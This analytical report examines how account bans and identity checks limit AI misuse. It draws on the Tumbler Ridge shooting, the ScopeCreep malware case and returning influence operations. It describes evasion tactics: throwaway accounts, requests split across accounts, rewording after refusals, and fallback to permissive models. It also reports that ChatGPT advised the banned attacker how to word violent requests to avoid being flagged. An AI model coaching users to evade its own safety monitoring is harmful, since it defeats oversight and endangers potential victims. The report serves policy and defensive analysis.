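# Throwaway accounts and the limits of identity checks against AI misuse

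## What a ban does and what an identity check can establish

Companies that sell access to AI models forbid uses such as planning violence, writing malicious software and committing fraud. They enforce these rules mainly by closing the accounts of people who break them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting*. It had banned 1.45 million in the previous six months.

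Those totals count accounts, and nobody outside the company can tell how many people they represent. One operator with ten thousand automated accounts adds as much to the total as ten thousand individuals with one account each. Not every banned user was dangerous, because Anthropic also bans people for signing up from a country it does not serve.

A banned user can often open another account, buy one or steal one. A throwaway account is one that somebody opens or buys for short use, so losing it to a ban matters little to them. The obvious remedy seems to be asking users to prove who they are, but how much this would help depends on how they reach the model and what the proof establishes.

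### Ways to reach a model

People outside most of Europe can use ChatGPT without an account, according to OpenAI's *The ChatGPT home page*. OpenAI then has their network address and some browser data, but not their name.

A free account gives the provider a name, contact details and a date of birth, all of which the user types in. A paid account adds payment details and a transaction history. For both, OpenAI also logs the network address, device identifiers, time zone and patterns of use, and receives further information from security partners, according to its *Europe privacy policy*. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* covers much the same data, including a phone number at sign-up. Providers can use such data for account linking, which means inferring from technical, payment or behavioural signals that one person or group runs several accounts.

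In August 2026, a free throwaway ChatGPT account also gave its user a weaker tool than a paid account did. Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026) reported that free accounts could use only GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in its family.

Programmers usually connect through an API key, a secret string that lets software use a model at the key owner's expense. The provider knows who owns the key, but the owner may be passing on requests from thousands of other people. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes such an arrangement at a financial-services company. Staff and internal applications identify themselves to a company gateway, which obtains the AI vendor's credential without showing it to them and records who made each call. The employer, not the AI provider, therefore knows which person sent a request.

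When people use a model through another company's cloud platform, how much the model's developer can see of them depends on the model and the contract. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models in its own data centres, monitors for abuse itself and does not make customers' prompts available to OpenAI. It also lets approved customers switch off human review, though automated review may continue. Google Cloud may log suspicious prompts to ordinary models for up to 90 days, but by default it exempts customers who have a master agreement with it. It is stricter with the outside models it classes as "Advanced AI", logging every prompt and response for up to 30 days. Customers who want Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 must agree to share that data with Anthropic.

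A reseller proxy hides the most about who is using a model. It passes its customers' requests to the model through accounts it controls, so the provider sees the reseller and not the customers. If the provider bans one of those accounts and the reseller has another ready, the customers may not notice. Customers also take a risk, because they cannot easily tell which model is answering. *KBF* (2026) audited 28 reseller connections and found that 7 gave answers statistically inconsistent with the advertised model. The mismatches clustered among connections advertising premium Claude models.

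### From flag to ban

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the company's enforcement procedure, which begins with automated detection. OpenAI scans what users write and upload using classifiers (programs that sort content into permitted and suspect), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known material. When these tools flag an account or conversation, trained staff review it alongside the surrounding messages and the user's behaviour over time, because software can detect an alarming phrase without identifying why someone wrote it. The reviewer may dismiss the flag, find a violation or pass the case on for closer examination. Google's *Abuse monitoring* describes a similar combination of automated and manual checks for the Gemini API.

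Detection often leads to something milder than a ban. On ChatGPT, OpenAI typically warns the user or blocks the answer, and reserves bans for "egregious behavior". It considers the severity of a violation and any earlier ones when it chooses a penalty, according to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*. Earlier violations can count only if OpenAI recognises that the same person committed them. Anthropic also issues warnings. For API customers, it bases them on violations across the whole account, which may mix the conduct of many people. It can put an entire organisation on hold, including members whose own accounts are in good standing.

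When OpenAI bans a user, it may close the account, close the user's other accounts and try to prevent new ones. OpenAI aims to ban the person, but it can only act on accounts it can connect to that person. To help make these connections, it may keep data about banned accounts after the ban.

A user banned by Anthropic can appeal by logging in to the banned account and filling out a form, which the safeguards team reviews. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and reversed 42,000 bans, or about 11%. In the previous six months it received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, or about 3%. The increase could reflect more mistaken bans or a different mix of people appealing. The reversal rate doesn't show how often bans are mistaken overall, because the owner of a throwaway account has little reason to appeal and some honest users leave without appealing.

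Referral to the police is a separate process. OpenAI investigates further when a case suggests serious real-world harm, and it notifies law enforcement when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. When it finds apparent child sexual abuse material, it bans the account and reports it to NCMEC, the American clearing house for such reports. A referral can reach the person behind an account if the account details lead the police to them.

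A ban by itself leaves the person with every answer already received, and they can still try again or go elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat actors may use different AI models at different points in their work. Even a provider that never let a banned user back would therefore not cut that user off from AI.

### What each sign-up check establishes

Identity checks differ in what they show about whoever is signing up: whether it is a person or a program, whether that person already has other accounts, who the person is, and what they intend to do.

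| Check | A person? | Unique? | Who? | Intent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | No | No | No | No |
| Phone number | Weak evidence | No, but can cap accounts per number | Not by itself | No |
| Payment card | Weak evidence | Weak evidence | In part | No |
| Government ID with live selfie | Yes, if genuine | Only if compared with earlier checks | Yes, if genuine | No |
| Checks on an organisation | Not for each user | For the organisation | For the organisation | In part |

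An email check shows only that somebody, or some program, can open a mailbox.

A phone number costs a little more to obtain, and a provider can limit how often it is used. OpenAI no longer requires one for a ChatGPT account but does require one before it issues a first API key, according to OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?*. The same number can be used for at most three such verifications, according to OpenAI's *How many times can I use the same phone number*. This limits how many accounts a person can verify with one number, but it doesn't show that the person has only one number. OpenAI allows the number from a deleted ChatGPT account to be reused after 30 days, unless it had disabled the account for a violation, so a banned user can lose the use of the number as well as the account.

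A bank or other payment card issuer has usually identified its customer, but the AI provider does not receive all of that information. The provider can check whether a payment goes through. A successful payment does not prove that the cardholder is the person using the account, and one person may hold several cards.

Checking a government ID against a live selfie connects a named document to a face in front of a camera. The Next Web's *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reported that Anthropic's terms allow it to require this of some users from 8 July 2026. The check doesn't by itself stop one person from opening several accounts, because a provider that keeps no searchable record of the passports it has checked will accept the same one twice. It also covers only one moment, so the verified person can hand the account to somebody else afterwards.

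Checks on an organisation, such as a company or university, can establish that it exists, who is responsible for it and what work it does. These checks give some evidence of intent, because a provider can compare the stated purpose with the organisation's known work. They do not show which employee will write the prompts.

None of these checks reads a mind. Somebody planning a first crime may have a valid passport and a clean record.

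### Identity verification and know-your-customer duties

Identity verification means checking that a person is who they claim to be. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which come from banking, require more. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defines KYC as verifying both the identity and the intent of clients before granting access. BlueDot Impact, which teaches courses on AI safety, describes how an AI company might apply the closely related practice of customer due diligence. The company would verify the customer's identity, ask what they want the model for, and build a risk profile of the activity that would look suspicious for that customer. It would then monitor use against the profile and report suspicious activity to the authorities.

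The risk profile matters because the same request can be innocent from one customer and alarming from another. In BlueDot Impact's example, a genuine security firm asks a model to find weaknesses in a bank's systems so the firm can fix them, and an unknown entity in North Korea asks for the same thing. The provider could not learn from a passport check alone what either customer normally does or whom it works for.

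AI providers already do part of this by monitoring use and referring some cases to the police, as described above, though often without a verified name. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) found that four large vendors offered authenticated accounts and traceable requests in some form, but called this "not full regulatory KYC". Ansari also explains why banking-style checks don't fit AI use well. A company renting computers to train a large model is a big, identifiable customer with one long job, whereas everyday use consists of a great many small requests, many of them generated by software.

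Some reports use these terms less strictly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), an industry report, groups "user verification protocols" with tiered access under access control. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses "KYC" for a government login service that makes it hard for a banned user to open a new account, which this report would call identity verification. The difference between identity verification and full KYC also affects honest users, because a passport check intrudes on their privacy once, while full KYC ties a verified name to a continuing record of what the person asks.

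### The cost of starting again

Clymer and colleagues also show how to measure the delay a ban causes. They propose that testers try to get forbidden answers out of a protected model. When the system would have banned a tester, it tells them so and adds time to their score instead of locking them out. The added time is how long a banned user would need to get back in, estimated from a separate team's attempts to get past the identity check and from expert judgement on methods too illegal to try.

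The same reasoning extends from time to money and risk. Replacement cost is what a banned user must spend, in all three, to regain the same access. Dividing it by what the user gets done on each account gives a simple relation:

**cost per unit of misuse = replacement cost ÷ useful work done before the ban**

In a hypothetical case where a new account costs $20 and yields 100 useful answers before the provider closes it, each answer costs 20 cents. If identity checks raise the price of an account to $60, each answer costs 60 cents. If faster detection instead closes the $20 account after 10 answers, each answer costs $2. With both changes, each answer costs $6.

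A provider can make accounts harder to replace through stronger sign-up checks and bans that extend to a phone number or a passport. It can also make each account less useful through quicker review, tighter usage limits and weaker models for new accounts. An identity check can do both. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) points out that defences which follow a user's behaviour across sessions need a stable identifier, such as an account. A user with a fresh account starts with a clean record and gets more done before the pattern shows, but the provider can act sooner if it recognises the person behind the account.

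The relation is an average, so it can be wrong for small jobs. A user who needs eight answers from an account that lasts for ten finishes before the ban and never has to buy a second account. In that case the provider has to block the answers or make the first account harder to get. The same price also deters some people more than others. Ansari rated thirteen of twenty governance mechanisms adequate against users with few resources, six against those with moderate resources and three against those with the most.

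Identity checks and bans also burden honest users. A sign-up check takes time and requires every new customer to give up some privacy, and BlueDot Impact warns that it could keep some people and businesses out altogether. Faster bans catch more innocent people unless detection also becomes more accurate. Someone banned by mistake faces the same cost of replacing an account as a criminal does, and if the ban is tied to their passport, a successful appeal may be their only honest way to regain access.

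## The Tumbler Ridge attacker's second ChatGPT account

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account whose user had described scenarios involving gun violence. Some staff who reviewed the case wanted to tell the police. Mother Jones (2026) reported that company leaders decided the case did not meet OpenAI's threshold for a referral, a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm. OpenAI banned the account and did not contact the police.

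Accounts differ on how many staff wanted a referral. Plaintiffs in British Columbia claim that about a dozen employees saw an imminent risk, according to Courthouse News. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reported that plaintiffs in California refer to two reviewers who recommended contacting the Canadian authorities.

The account belonged to Jesse Van Rootselaar, from the remote town of Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia. On 10 February 2026, when she was 18, she killed her mother and her 11-year-old brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at her former school before killing herself. The attack injured about two dozen other people, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

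OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the attack, as the force confirmed in the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*. Once the attacker's name was public, the company found that she had used a second ChatGPT account despite being banned, and it gave the police that information as well.

### OpenAI's letter to the Canadian government

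Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, met OpenAI on 24 February with three other ministers and a parliamentary secretary. Two days later, the company's vice president of global policy sent Solomon a letter explaining what had happened (O'Leary, 2026). She wrote that OpenAI already had a system for identifying repeat violators, including people who lose an account for violent activity and then try to open another, but the system had missed the attacker's second account.

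She also wrote that OpenAI had begun revising its rules for referring users to police some months earlier. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. The criteria also cover a user who may be about to commit violence, even if the user never mentions a target, a method and a time. Under the revised rules, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025.

The letter contained four sets of commitments:

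- **Police referral.** OpenAI would keep strengthening its criteria with the Canadian government and outside experts, including how it judges an imminent and credible risk and how open it is about its reports to police.
- **Police contacts.** It would set up direct points of contact with Canadian law enforcement.
- **Help for users in distress.** ChatGPT would direct people to support in their own country or region, such as a local helpline, when it knows where they are.
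- **Repeat violators.** OpenAI would improve its detection of people evading bans, give priority to the most dangerous offenders, and periodically reassess the thresholds at which its automated systems flag possible violence.

O'Leary gave no figures for how many banned users return or what share of them the system catches. OpenAI has since said its detection of repeat violators has improved, but without such figures outsiders can't tell by how much.

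### What followed

*OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* (Turki, 2026) reports that OpenAI created the direct channel to the police. In a letter dated 23 April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting law enforcement to the banned account. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

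Solomon had said in February that every option was open, including regulating chatbots, according to eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account* (2026). In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, Owen and Hayes urged the government to bring consumer chatbots under a planned online harms law. In late September, British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, was still calling for mandatory regulation.

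The parents of a girl wounded at the school filed a civil claim in British Columbia in March, according to Fortune (2026). Other families sued in federal court in San Francisco in April. Witnesses to the shooting filed 30 more suits around the start of September, and Eby blamed OpenAI for these suits, saying it had abandoned mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province sued on 21 September, seeking damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026).

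In one of the April complaints, lawyers for Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old survivor, allege that OpenAI's own customer-service pages told people with deactivated accounts how to register again immediately with a different email address (Mother Jones, *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting*, 2026). If they are right, replacing the banned account took the attacker almost no money or time, and OpenAI's support pages undermined the work of its enforcement team.

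By mid-November OpenAI faced 41 suits in the California court and had asked the judge to dismiss them all. It argued that it had no duty to warn the police and that the US First Amendment's protection of free speech covers conversations with chatbots. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to seal the attacker's conversations in full. She ordered the plaintiffs to file their amended complaints publicly on 8 December, with narrow redactions for weapons instructions and the names of third parties. OpenAI asked for dismissal again on 7 December, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). The two sides were still arguing over the complete logs, and the RCMP's criminal investigation remained open.

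### What is known about the second account

Until September 2026, the public knew almost nothing about the second account's contents. Mark Follman, a journalist at Mother Jones, then published a description based on what he called "significant portions" of the attacker's ChatGPT history and on several sources. He told Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI*, that the two accounts contained long fantasies about mass killing and discussions of firearms and explosives.

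According to Follman, the attacker used the second account to tell ChatGPT what had happened to the first. The chatbot explained why OpenAI's systems had flagged her and advised her on how to word violent requests to avoid being flagged again. It sometimes refused her requests, but she got around some refusals by slightly changing her prompts. On the day of the attack, she asked about the timing of past school shootings. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) noted that Follman's article did not describe its sources.

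OpenAI told the court that the plaintiffs had quoted the conversations selectively, and that ChatGPT had refused the attacker's requests over 1,800 times and pointed her to professional help over 500 times. Those counts don't resolve this dispute, because a user who rewords a refused request until it succeeds also produces many refusals.

OpenAI has not said publicly when she opened the second account. In its court filing, OpenAI describes her complaining about updates it made in autumn 2025, which implies that she was back on ChatGPT by then or soon afterwards. The company also has not said why its system for catching repeat violators failed. It declined to tell Follman whether any automated system ever flagged the second account and, if so, what it did in response.

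### Why returning users are hard to find

Account linking relies on ambiguous signals. Two sisters may share a laptop, and thousands of students may share a school's internet connection. One person may also use two accounts that have little in common.

Suppose a provider has 1 billion accounts, 100,000 of which belong to banned users who have come back. Its detector catches 90% of these returning users and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

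| | Accounts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Returning banned users | 100,000 | 90,000 |
| Everyone else | 999,900,000 | 999,900 |
| Total | 1,000,000,000 | 1,089,900 |

Only about 8% of the flags are correct. Returning users are so rare that even a tiny error rate among everyone else produces eleven false flags for every correct one, which statisticians call a base-rate problem. A provider that banned every flagged account would shut out about a million innocent people and still miss 10,000 returning users.

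The provider could have staff check each flag before acting. At five minutes per flag, that would take about 91,000 hours, or a year's work for about 45 people, which a large company could afford. But the reviewers may have no better evidence than the detector used, and five minutes may not be enough to tell whether two accounts from the same house belong to one person.

Giving priority to the most dangerous offenders, as O'Leary promised, reduces the number of cases to review. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 returning users had been banned over violence, and the provider looks only for them. If the chance of a false match falls in proportion to the number of banned people on the list, the detector produces about 900 correct flags and 10,000 wrong ones. The share of correct flags is still about 8%, but reviewers have about 11,000 cases to examine instead of more than a million, so they can spend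 far longer on each.

They could narrow the search further by examining only matched accounts that have also triggered a warning for violent content. This would remove most of the false matches, because few ordinary users trigger such warnings. But it would also miss a returning user who had learned to avoid the warnings, which, according to Follman, ChatGPT had been teaching the attacker to do.

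OpenAI's error rates are not public, so the example can't explain why the company missed her. But it shows that a system that catches nine in ten returning users can still miss some dangerous people.

### Whether an identity check would have stopped her

Identity checks could have blocked the second account only if OpenAI had checked the attacker's ID on both accounts and compared the second check with a list of people it had banned. If OpenAI had checked her ID only on the second account, it might have seen only a new customer with a valid ID.

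OpenAI would also have had to select her second account for an ID check. It asks only some ChatGPT users for ID, and it would have had no obvious reason to single out an account it had not connected to the ban. Checking everyone would avoid that problem, but it would mean asking hundreds of millions of people for their documents. Even then, she could have used ChatGPT without an account, unless OpenAI had also ended that option.

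The way OpenAI found the second account suggests that knowing the attacker's name helped, though O'Leary did not explain how the name led the company to it. Searching for one known person after a crime is also much easier than checking every new account against a long list of banned users.

It is less clear that blocking the account would have prevented the killings. If Follman's description is accurate, a block would have taken away her source of violent scenarios and a chatbot that would discuss them. The Gebala family's lawyers argue that ChatGPT deepened her fixation and pushed her towards the attack. Specialists in threat assessment told Mother Jones that chatbots make it easier for a troubled person to move from violent thoughts to action. That makes the lawyers' claim plausible, but it doesn't show how much ChatGPT contributed in her case.

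She could also have switched to another company's model. OpenAI told the court that after several cautious answers she wrote that she would use another AI model, and that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. OpenAI offers this as evidence that its safeguards worked. It also suggests that a ban by one company might have achieved little, since someone willing to change providers over unhelpful answers could also do so after losing an account.

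Recognising her might have been more useful than just turning her away. If OpenAI had known that someone it had banned over gun violence was back, its reviewers would have had a reason to read her new conversations and reconsider telling the police, with more evidence than they had in June 2025. But under the threshold in force at the time of the ban, they might still have decided not to tell the police.

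OpenAI could have referred the user to police in June 2025 without finding a second account. It has attributed its decision not to do so to the level of risk it saw, and O'Leary did not suggest that uncertainty about the user's identity played any part. A referral, unlike an identity check alone, would have given police the information eight months before the attack, though nobody can know what they would have done with it.

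### The case for and against telling the police more often

OpenAI defended its threshold for police referrals by telling the Globe and Mail that referring users too often could distress a young person if officers turned up unannounced. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* relays this defence. It was published by Edelson PC, a law firm that has sued OpenAI.

The low base rate of attacks strengthens that objection. Many people write violent fiction, vent their anger or ask about crimes in the news, and very few of them attack anyone. A lower threshold would therefore send the police to many harmless people for each dangerous one. Users who expected this might stop mentioning violent or suicidal thoughts to a chatbot, which then couldn't direct them to help.

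Supporters of wider referral can answer that companies don't need to send every automated flag to the police. In this case, software had already flagged the account, trained staff had read it, and some of them thought it dangerous. The extra intrusion would have been disclosing one reviewed case. Threat-assessment specialists also told Mother Jones about other high-risk cases in which somebody intervened before any violence.

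The plaintiffs rely on *Tarasoff*, a California case that established that psychotherapists have a duty to protect people their patients threaten. They argue that ChatGPT played a similar role to a psychotherapist for some users, including the attacker. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, and that the duty concerns serious threats against a "readily identifiable person". Follman reported that the first account was banned for discussing an attack on a famous shopping mall, which is a place rather than an identifiable person.

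The therapist comparison also has a practical weakness. A therapist knows the patient and can ask more questions before deciding whether to break a confidence, while OpenAI's reviewers had a written record of someone they had never met. Under its revised criteria, OpenAI tries to make up for this by bringing in behavioural experts. The company says it would now refer the account, which is strong evidence that the old rule was too narrow for this case. O'Leary did not estimate how many harmless users the new rule would also expose to a police visit.

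Identity checks would make each referral to the police more consequential. With a verified name, the police could find a dangerous user faster and would be less likely to go to the wrong person. But verified names would also be attached to the conversations of users whom reviewers misjudged.

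## A malware developer's disposable accounts and operations that returned after bans

Unlike the Tumbler Ridge attacker, who opened a second account after losing her first, a Russian-speaking malware developer switched accounts without waiting to be banned. According to OpenAI's *Operation “ScopeCreep”* (2025), the developer signed up for ChatGPT with a temporary email address, held one conversation about one small improvement to the malware, then abandoned the account and opened another. OpenAI calls the developer a "threat actor", which could mean one person or a group.

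### The ScopeCreep case

The developer was building malware for Windows. They hid it in a copy of a popular gaming tool that draws an aiming crosshair on the screen, and posted the copy on a public code-sharing site. When someone ran the copy, it downloaded more malicious files designed to take greater control of the computer, avoid detection, and send back stolen passwords and browser login data.

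The developer mostly used ChatGPT to fix code and make small additions, pasting in broken code and error messages. Some requests looked suspicious, such as one for help making antivirus software ignore certain files. Others, such as a question about a failing web connection, could have come from any programmer.

OpenAI found the accounts anyway. It credits a "scaled cyber abuse detection process" but doesn't explain how it connected one account to the next. The code and errors the developer pasted may have helped, because they showed OpenAI the developer's tools and the live servers that controlled the malware. If the same unfinished program appeared across accounts, that would be strong evidence of a single operator.

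OpenAI banned every account it associated with the activity and worked with the code-sharing site to take down the malicious copy. The takedown probably mattered more than the bans, because it cut off one route to new victims. If the developer kept to their usual routine, they had already abandoned most of the accounts, and they could replace each one with little more than a new email address.

OpenAI judged that it had caught the operation in its early stages. It saw no evidence of wide distribution and did not consider the malware's capabilities particularly novel. It did not publish how many accounts the developer used, how long the activity lasted or whether the developer came back.

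### How splitting hides a project

A user can split a harmful project into small, ordinary-looking requests, which give the model less reason to refuse. Spreading the project across several accounts leaves the provider with too little history on any one of them to see what the requests add up to.

OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking operator who relied mainly on splitting malware requests into smaller ones. ChatGPT refused to write openly malicious programs, so the operator asked for components that also have innocent uses and probably assembled them elsewhere. The operator kept a small number of accounts and returned to the same code across conversations. OpenAI linked the accounts to criminal groups after seeing evidence of the work in those groups' messaging channel, and disabled all the accounts.

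Around the same time, OpenAI banned a cluster of Korean-language accounts. Each account appeared to have one job, such as converting a browser extension or configuring a server, and many were active only during short periods.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an operator in Iran who used free accounts across 16 single-person organisations to build malware and fake login pages aimed at other Iranians. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the operator broke the project into ordinary web-development tasks and spread them over smaller sessions. Anthropic gave no refusal rate for the divided requests, so how much this tactic helped is unknown.

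Account history matters because evidence about an account's owner can build up over several requests. Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to a malware developer, and malware developers make a certain type of request twice as often as other users. Each such request from an account doubles the odds that it belongs to a malware developer.

| Such requests seen on one account | Chance that it belongs to a malware developer |
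|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 15 | 25% |
| 20 | 91% |

After 20 requests from one account, the provider has good reason to investigate. If the developer makes each request from a new account, the provider sees 20 accounts that each look almost certainly innocent. The calculation exaggerates how quickly suspicion should grow because it treats every request as independent evidence, and an honest security researcher who asks one such question will probably ask several.

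The provider can recover the missing history by linking the accounts and judging their requests together. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*, discussed earlier, supports the general approach of tracking behaviour across sessions. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that it looks for patterns of behaviour because many individual requests, such as translating a text or modifying code, could be innocent or abusive. Anthropic builds detectors around the habits of operations it has already banned.

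Linking accounts can also produce false suspicion. If a provider wrongly connects the accounts of several security researchers, their innocent questions may together look like one malware project.

Even a complete account history may not reveal the purpose of the work. Anthropic banned a Russia-based user who was buying goods with both civilian and military uses, probably for government and defence customers. Individually, the requests for price quotes, tender documents and supplier searches looked mundane. The user also had Claude write briefings that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls, but a more careful user could have left that explanation out.

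### Operations that came back

In October 2024, OpenAI described a Russian influence operation that it called Stop News, which ran websites posing as news outlets in Africa and the UK. A year later, OpenAI reported that it had banned another set of accounts that appeared to be continuing the work. According to OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025), the operators now made far fewer images with ChatGPT. They used it to write scripts for short videos and tried other companies' tools to produce the videos. Few people seem to have noticed the operation. Its main X account had 172 followers in August 2025, and none of its posts appeared to have more than four reposts.

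An influence operation with likely links to Iran also returned. OpenAI first disrupted it in August 2024 and reported banning it again in June 2025. By then, the operators were taking more care to keep the parts of their work separate. OpenAI also believed that an operation connected to a marketing company in the Philippines had tried several times to return after its first ban, but did not say how far those attempts got. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that large scam centres very often try to restart after a disruption and change some of their habits to avoid detection.

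Anthropic banned one operator who was back within days. The operator ran a platform that gave life-science researchers covert access to Claude from countries Anthropic does not serve. Anthropic investigated after its safeguards blocked a request for help with a grant application, which proposed experiments that could make a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that disguised users' locations, and shared its findings with governments and other AI companies.

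Within weeks, the operator was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions registered under new identities. The researchers kept accessing Claude through partner services that did not retain their data. Anthropic did not allege that the researchers intended harm, and similar research can support vaccines and treatments. But the case shows that a determined operator can recover quickly even when a provider does much more than close accounts.

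The scam centres, marketing companies and research platform were businesses, so they had a financial reason to regain access and could treat new accounts as an ordinary expense. A lone user who earns nothing from the activity might give up sooner, although the Tumbler Ridge attacker did not.

### What the threat reports leave out

OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had reported on more than 40 networks since February 2024, a tiny number compared with the millions of accounts that Anthropic alone banned in 2026. Anthropic warned that the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it had found. These cases are therefore little evidence of how often an ordinary banned user returns.

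The reports also cover only operations that somebody caught, and careless operators are easier to catch. Anthropic describes Iranian propaganda workers who used foreign phone numbers and disguised their internet connections, but repeatedly told Claude where they were and which institution employed them. A developer who carefully split a project across accounts and never attracted attention would not appear in any report, so the published cases probably make splitting look easier to detect than it is.

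The same problem affects the record of returns. Suppose ten banned operations come back and the provider recognises three of them. It will report three returns that ended in another ban. The other seven will go unreported, or be reported as new operations if the provider catches them without noticing the connection.

It can be hard to tell whether a banned operation has returned, even with some evidence. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes how an X account connected to one Chinese operation shared images previously posted by accounts from another. OpenAI did not consider this enough to prove a connection, since unrelated propagandists can copy the same pictures.

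Few of the case studies give both the date an operation started and the date of the ban, and most don't say what happened afterwards. Without that information, outsiders can't estimate how much useful work the operators got from each account or what it took them to start again.

### Moving to another model

A banned user can also switch to another company's model. In October 2025, OpenAI reported a link between an actor it had disrupted in 2024 and an operation Anthropic had exposed earlier in 2025. In a later case, OpenAI warned Anthropic about an operation that had returned to ChatGPT, and Anthropic investigated and found a user in Kenya mass-producing political posts with Claude. Neither case shows that a ban caused the move, because operators may use several models from the start.

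The developer of the research platform described above added an automatic fallback that used more permissive models for biology requests Claude would refuse. Before releasing the change, the developer tested it with requests that Claude normally rejects, and the test failed if any of them reached Claude.

Open-weight models are even harder to control. Anyone can download one and run it on their own computer, where no provider can monitor the conversations or close an account. The developer can stop hosting the model but cannot recall the copies people already have.

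A consultant used Claude to help build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's state intelligence service. The finished platform used AI models installed on the agency's own premises. Anthropic's ban interrupted the consultant's engineering work but did not affect the platform, which was already in use.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a campaign that apparently went ahead without ChatGPT's help. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT for a plan to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but at the end of the month the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign.

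The user's other reports described hundreds of staff using open-weight models, especially Chinese ones, on local computers. OpenAI could not confirm those claims, and it did not establish that another model wrote the plan ChatGPT had refused to write. With that many staff, people could have written it. The campaign also achieved little. The YouTube videos OpenAI found had single-digit view counts.

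Switching to another model has drawbacks, however. The Chinese operators in OpenAI's June 2026 report disguised their location to use ChatGPT, even though Chinese models were available. OpenAI could not tell why the operators preferred ChatGPT, but they evidently thought it was worth the extra trouble.

The alternative may also be less useful. In another of the biology cases, a researcher in a country Anthropic does not serve was planning experiments to adapt a dangerous bird flu virus to mammals. Safeguards on Anthropic's stronger models blocked such work, so the researcher used two weaker ones. Anthropic estimated that these provided mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design.

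The option of switching limits how much a ban can cost someone. For a user who chooses the cheaper way to continue:

**cost of a ban to the user = the smaller of replacement cost and switching cost**

Switching cost here includes the extra money and time needed to use the best alternative, and any loss of quality. Suppose a new account costs $20 and switching would cost the equivalent of $50. A banned user buys another account, so the ban costs them $20. If identity checks raise the price of an account to $60, the user switches instead and loses the equivalent of $50. Raising the price to $200 makes no further difference to this user.

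Whether the public is safer after the switch depends on what the user switches to. Moving to a weaker model may prevent some harm, but if the user runs it privately, investigators can no longer see the project.

### What providers gain from finding an operation

OpenAI argues that criminals and propagandists expose themselves by using its models. In the ScopeCreep case, it wrote that the developer's attempt to work faster with ChatGPT had given the company a chance to identify the malware early.

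In a second example, from OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts promoting an organisation that called itself an expert community based in Israel. Investigators followed the posts to its website and found that 34 of the 36 articles they checked, all attributed to experts, had been copied from elsewhere. They also found a "sovereignty index" that portrayed Russia favourably. ChatGPT had played only a small part in the operation, but the posts led OpenAI to the rest of it.

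This kind of exposure can do more lasting damage than a ban. An operator can replace a ChatGPT account in minutes, but may need months to rebuild a website's reputation or a network of social media accounts. AI providers can also warn other companies, which may then remove parts of the operation that the providers don't control.

The benefit comes from watching the accounts, though, so a quick ban can end it. The same user came back to ChatGPT with a status report, which is how OpenAI learned that the campaign against Takaichi had gone ahead. If OpenAI had closed the account as soon as the model refused the first request, it might have missed that evidence. Leaving an account open also gives its user more time to get help from the model, so waiting is easier to justify when the model is refusing the dangerous requests.

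The evidence that bans delay operators for long is weaker. The reports contain no general estimate of the delay, and in the research platform's case it was only days. Returning operators have to change their methods, which takes effort, but the changes can make them harder to find next time. OpenAI found scammers removing long dashes from ChatGPT's writing, apparently because people had begun to treat the dashes as a sign of AI.

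### What an identity check would change

Identity checks could have disrupted the ScopeCreep developer's routine if OpenAI had required them for every new account and recognised repeat customers. The developer would then have had to keep the whole project under one identity, where its purpose would be easier to see, or find someone else's identity for each new conversation.

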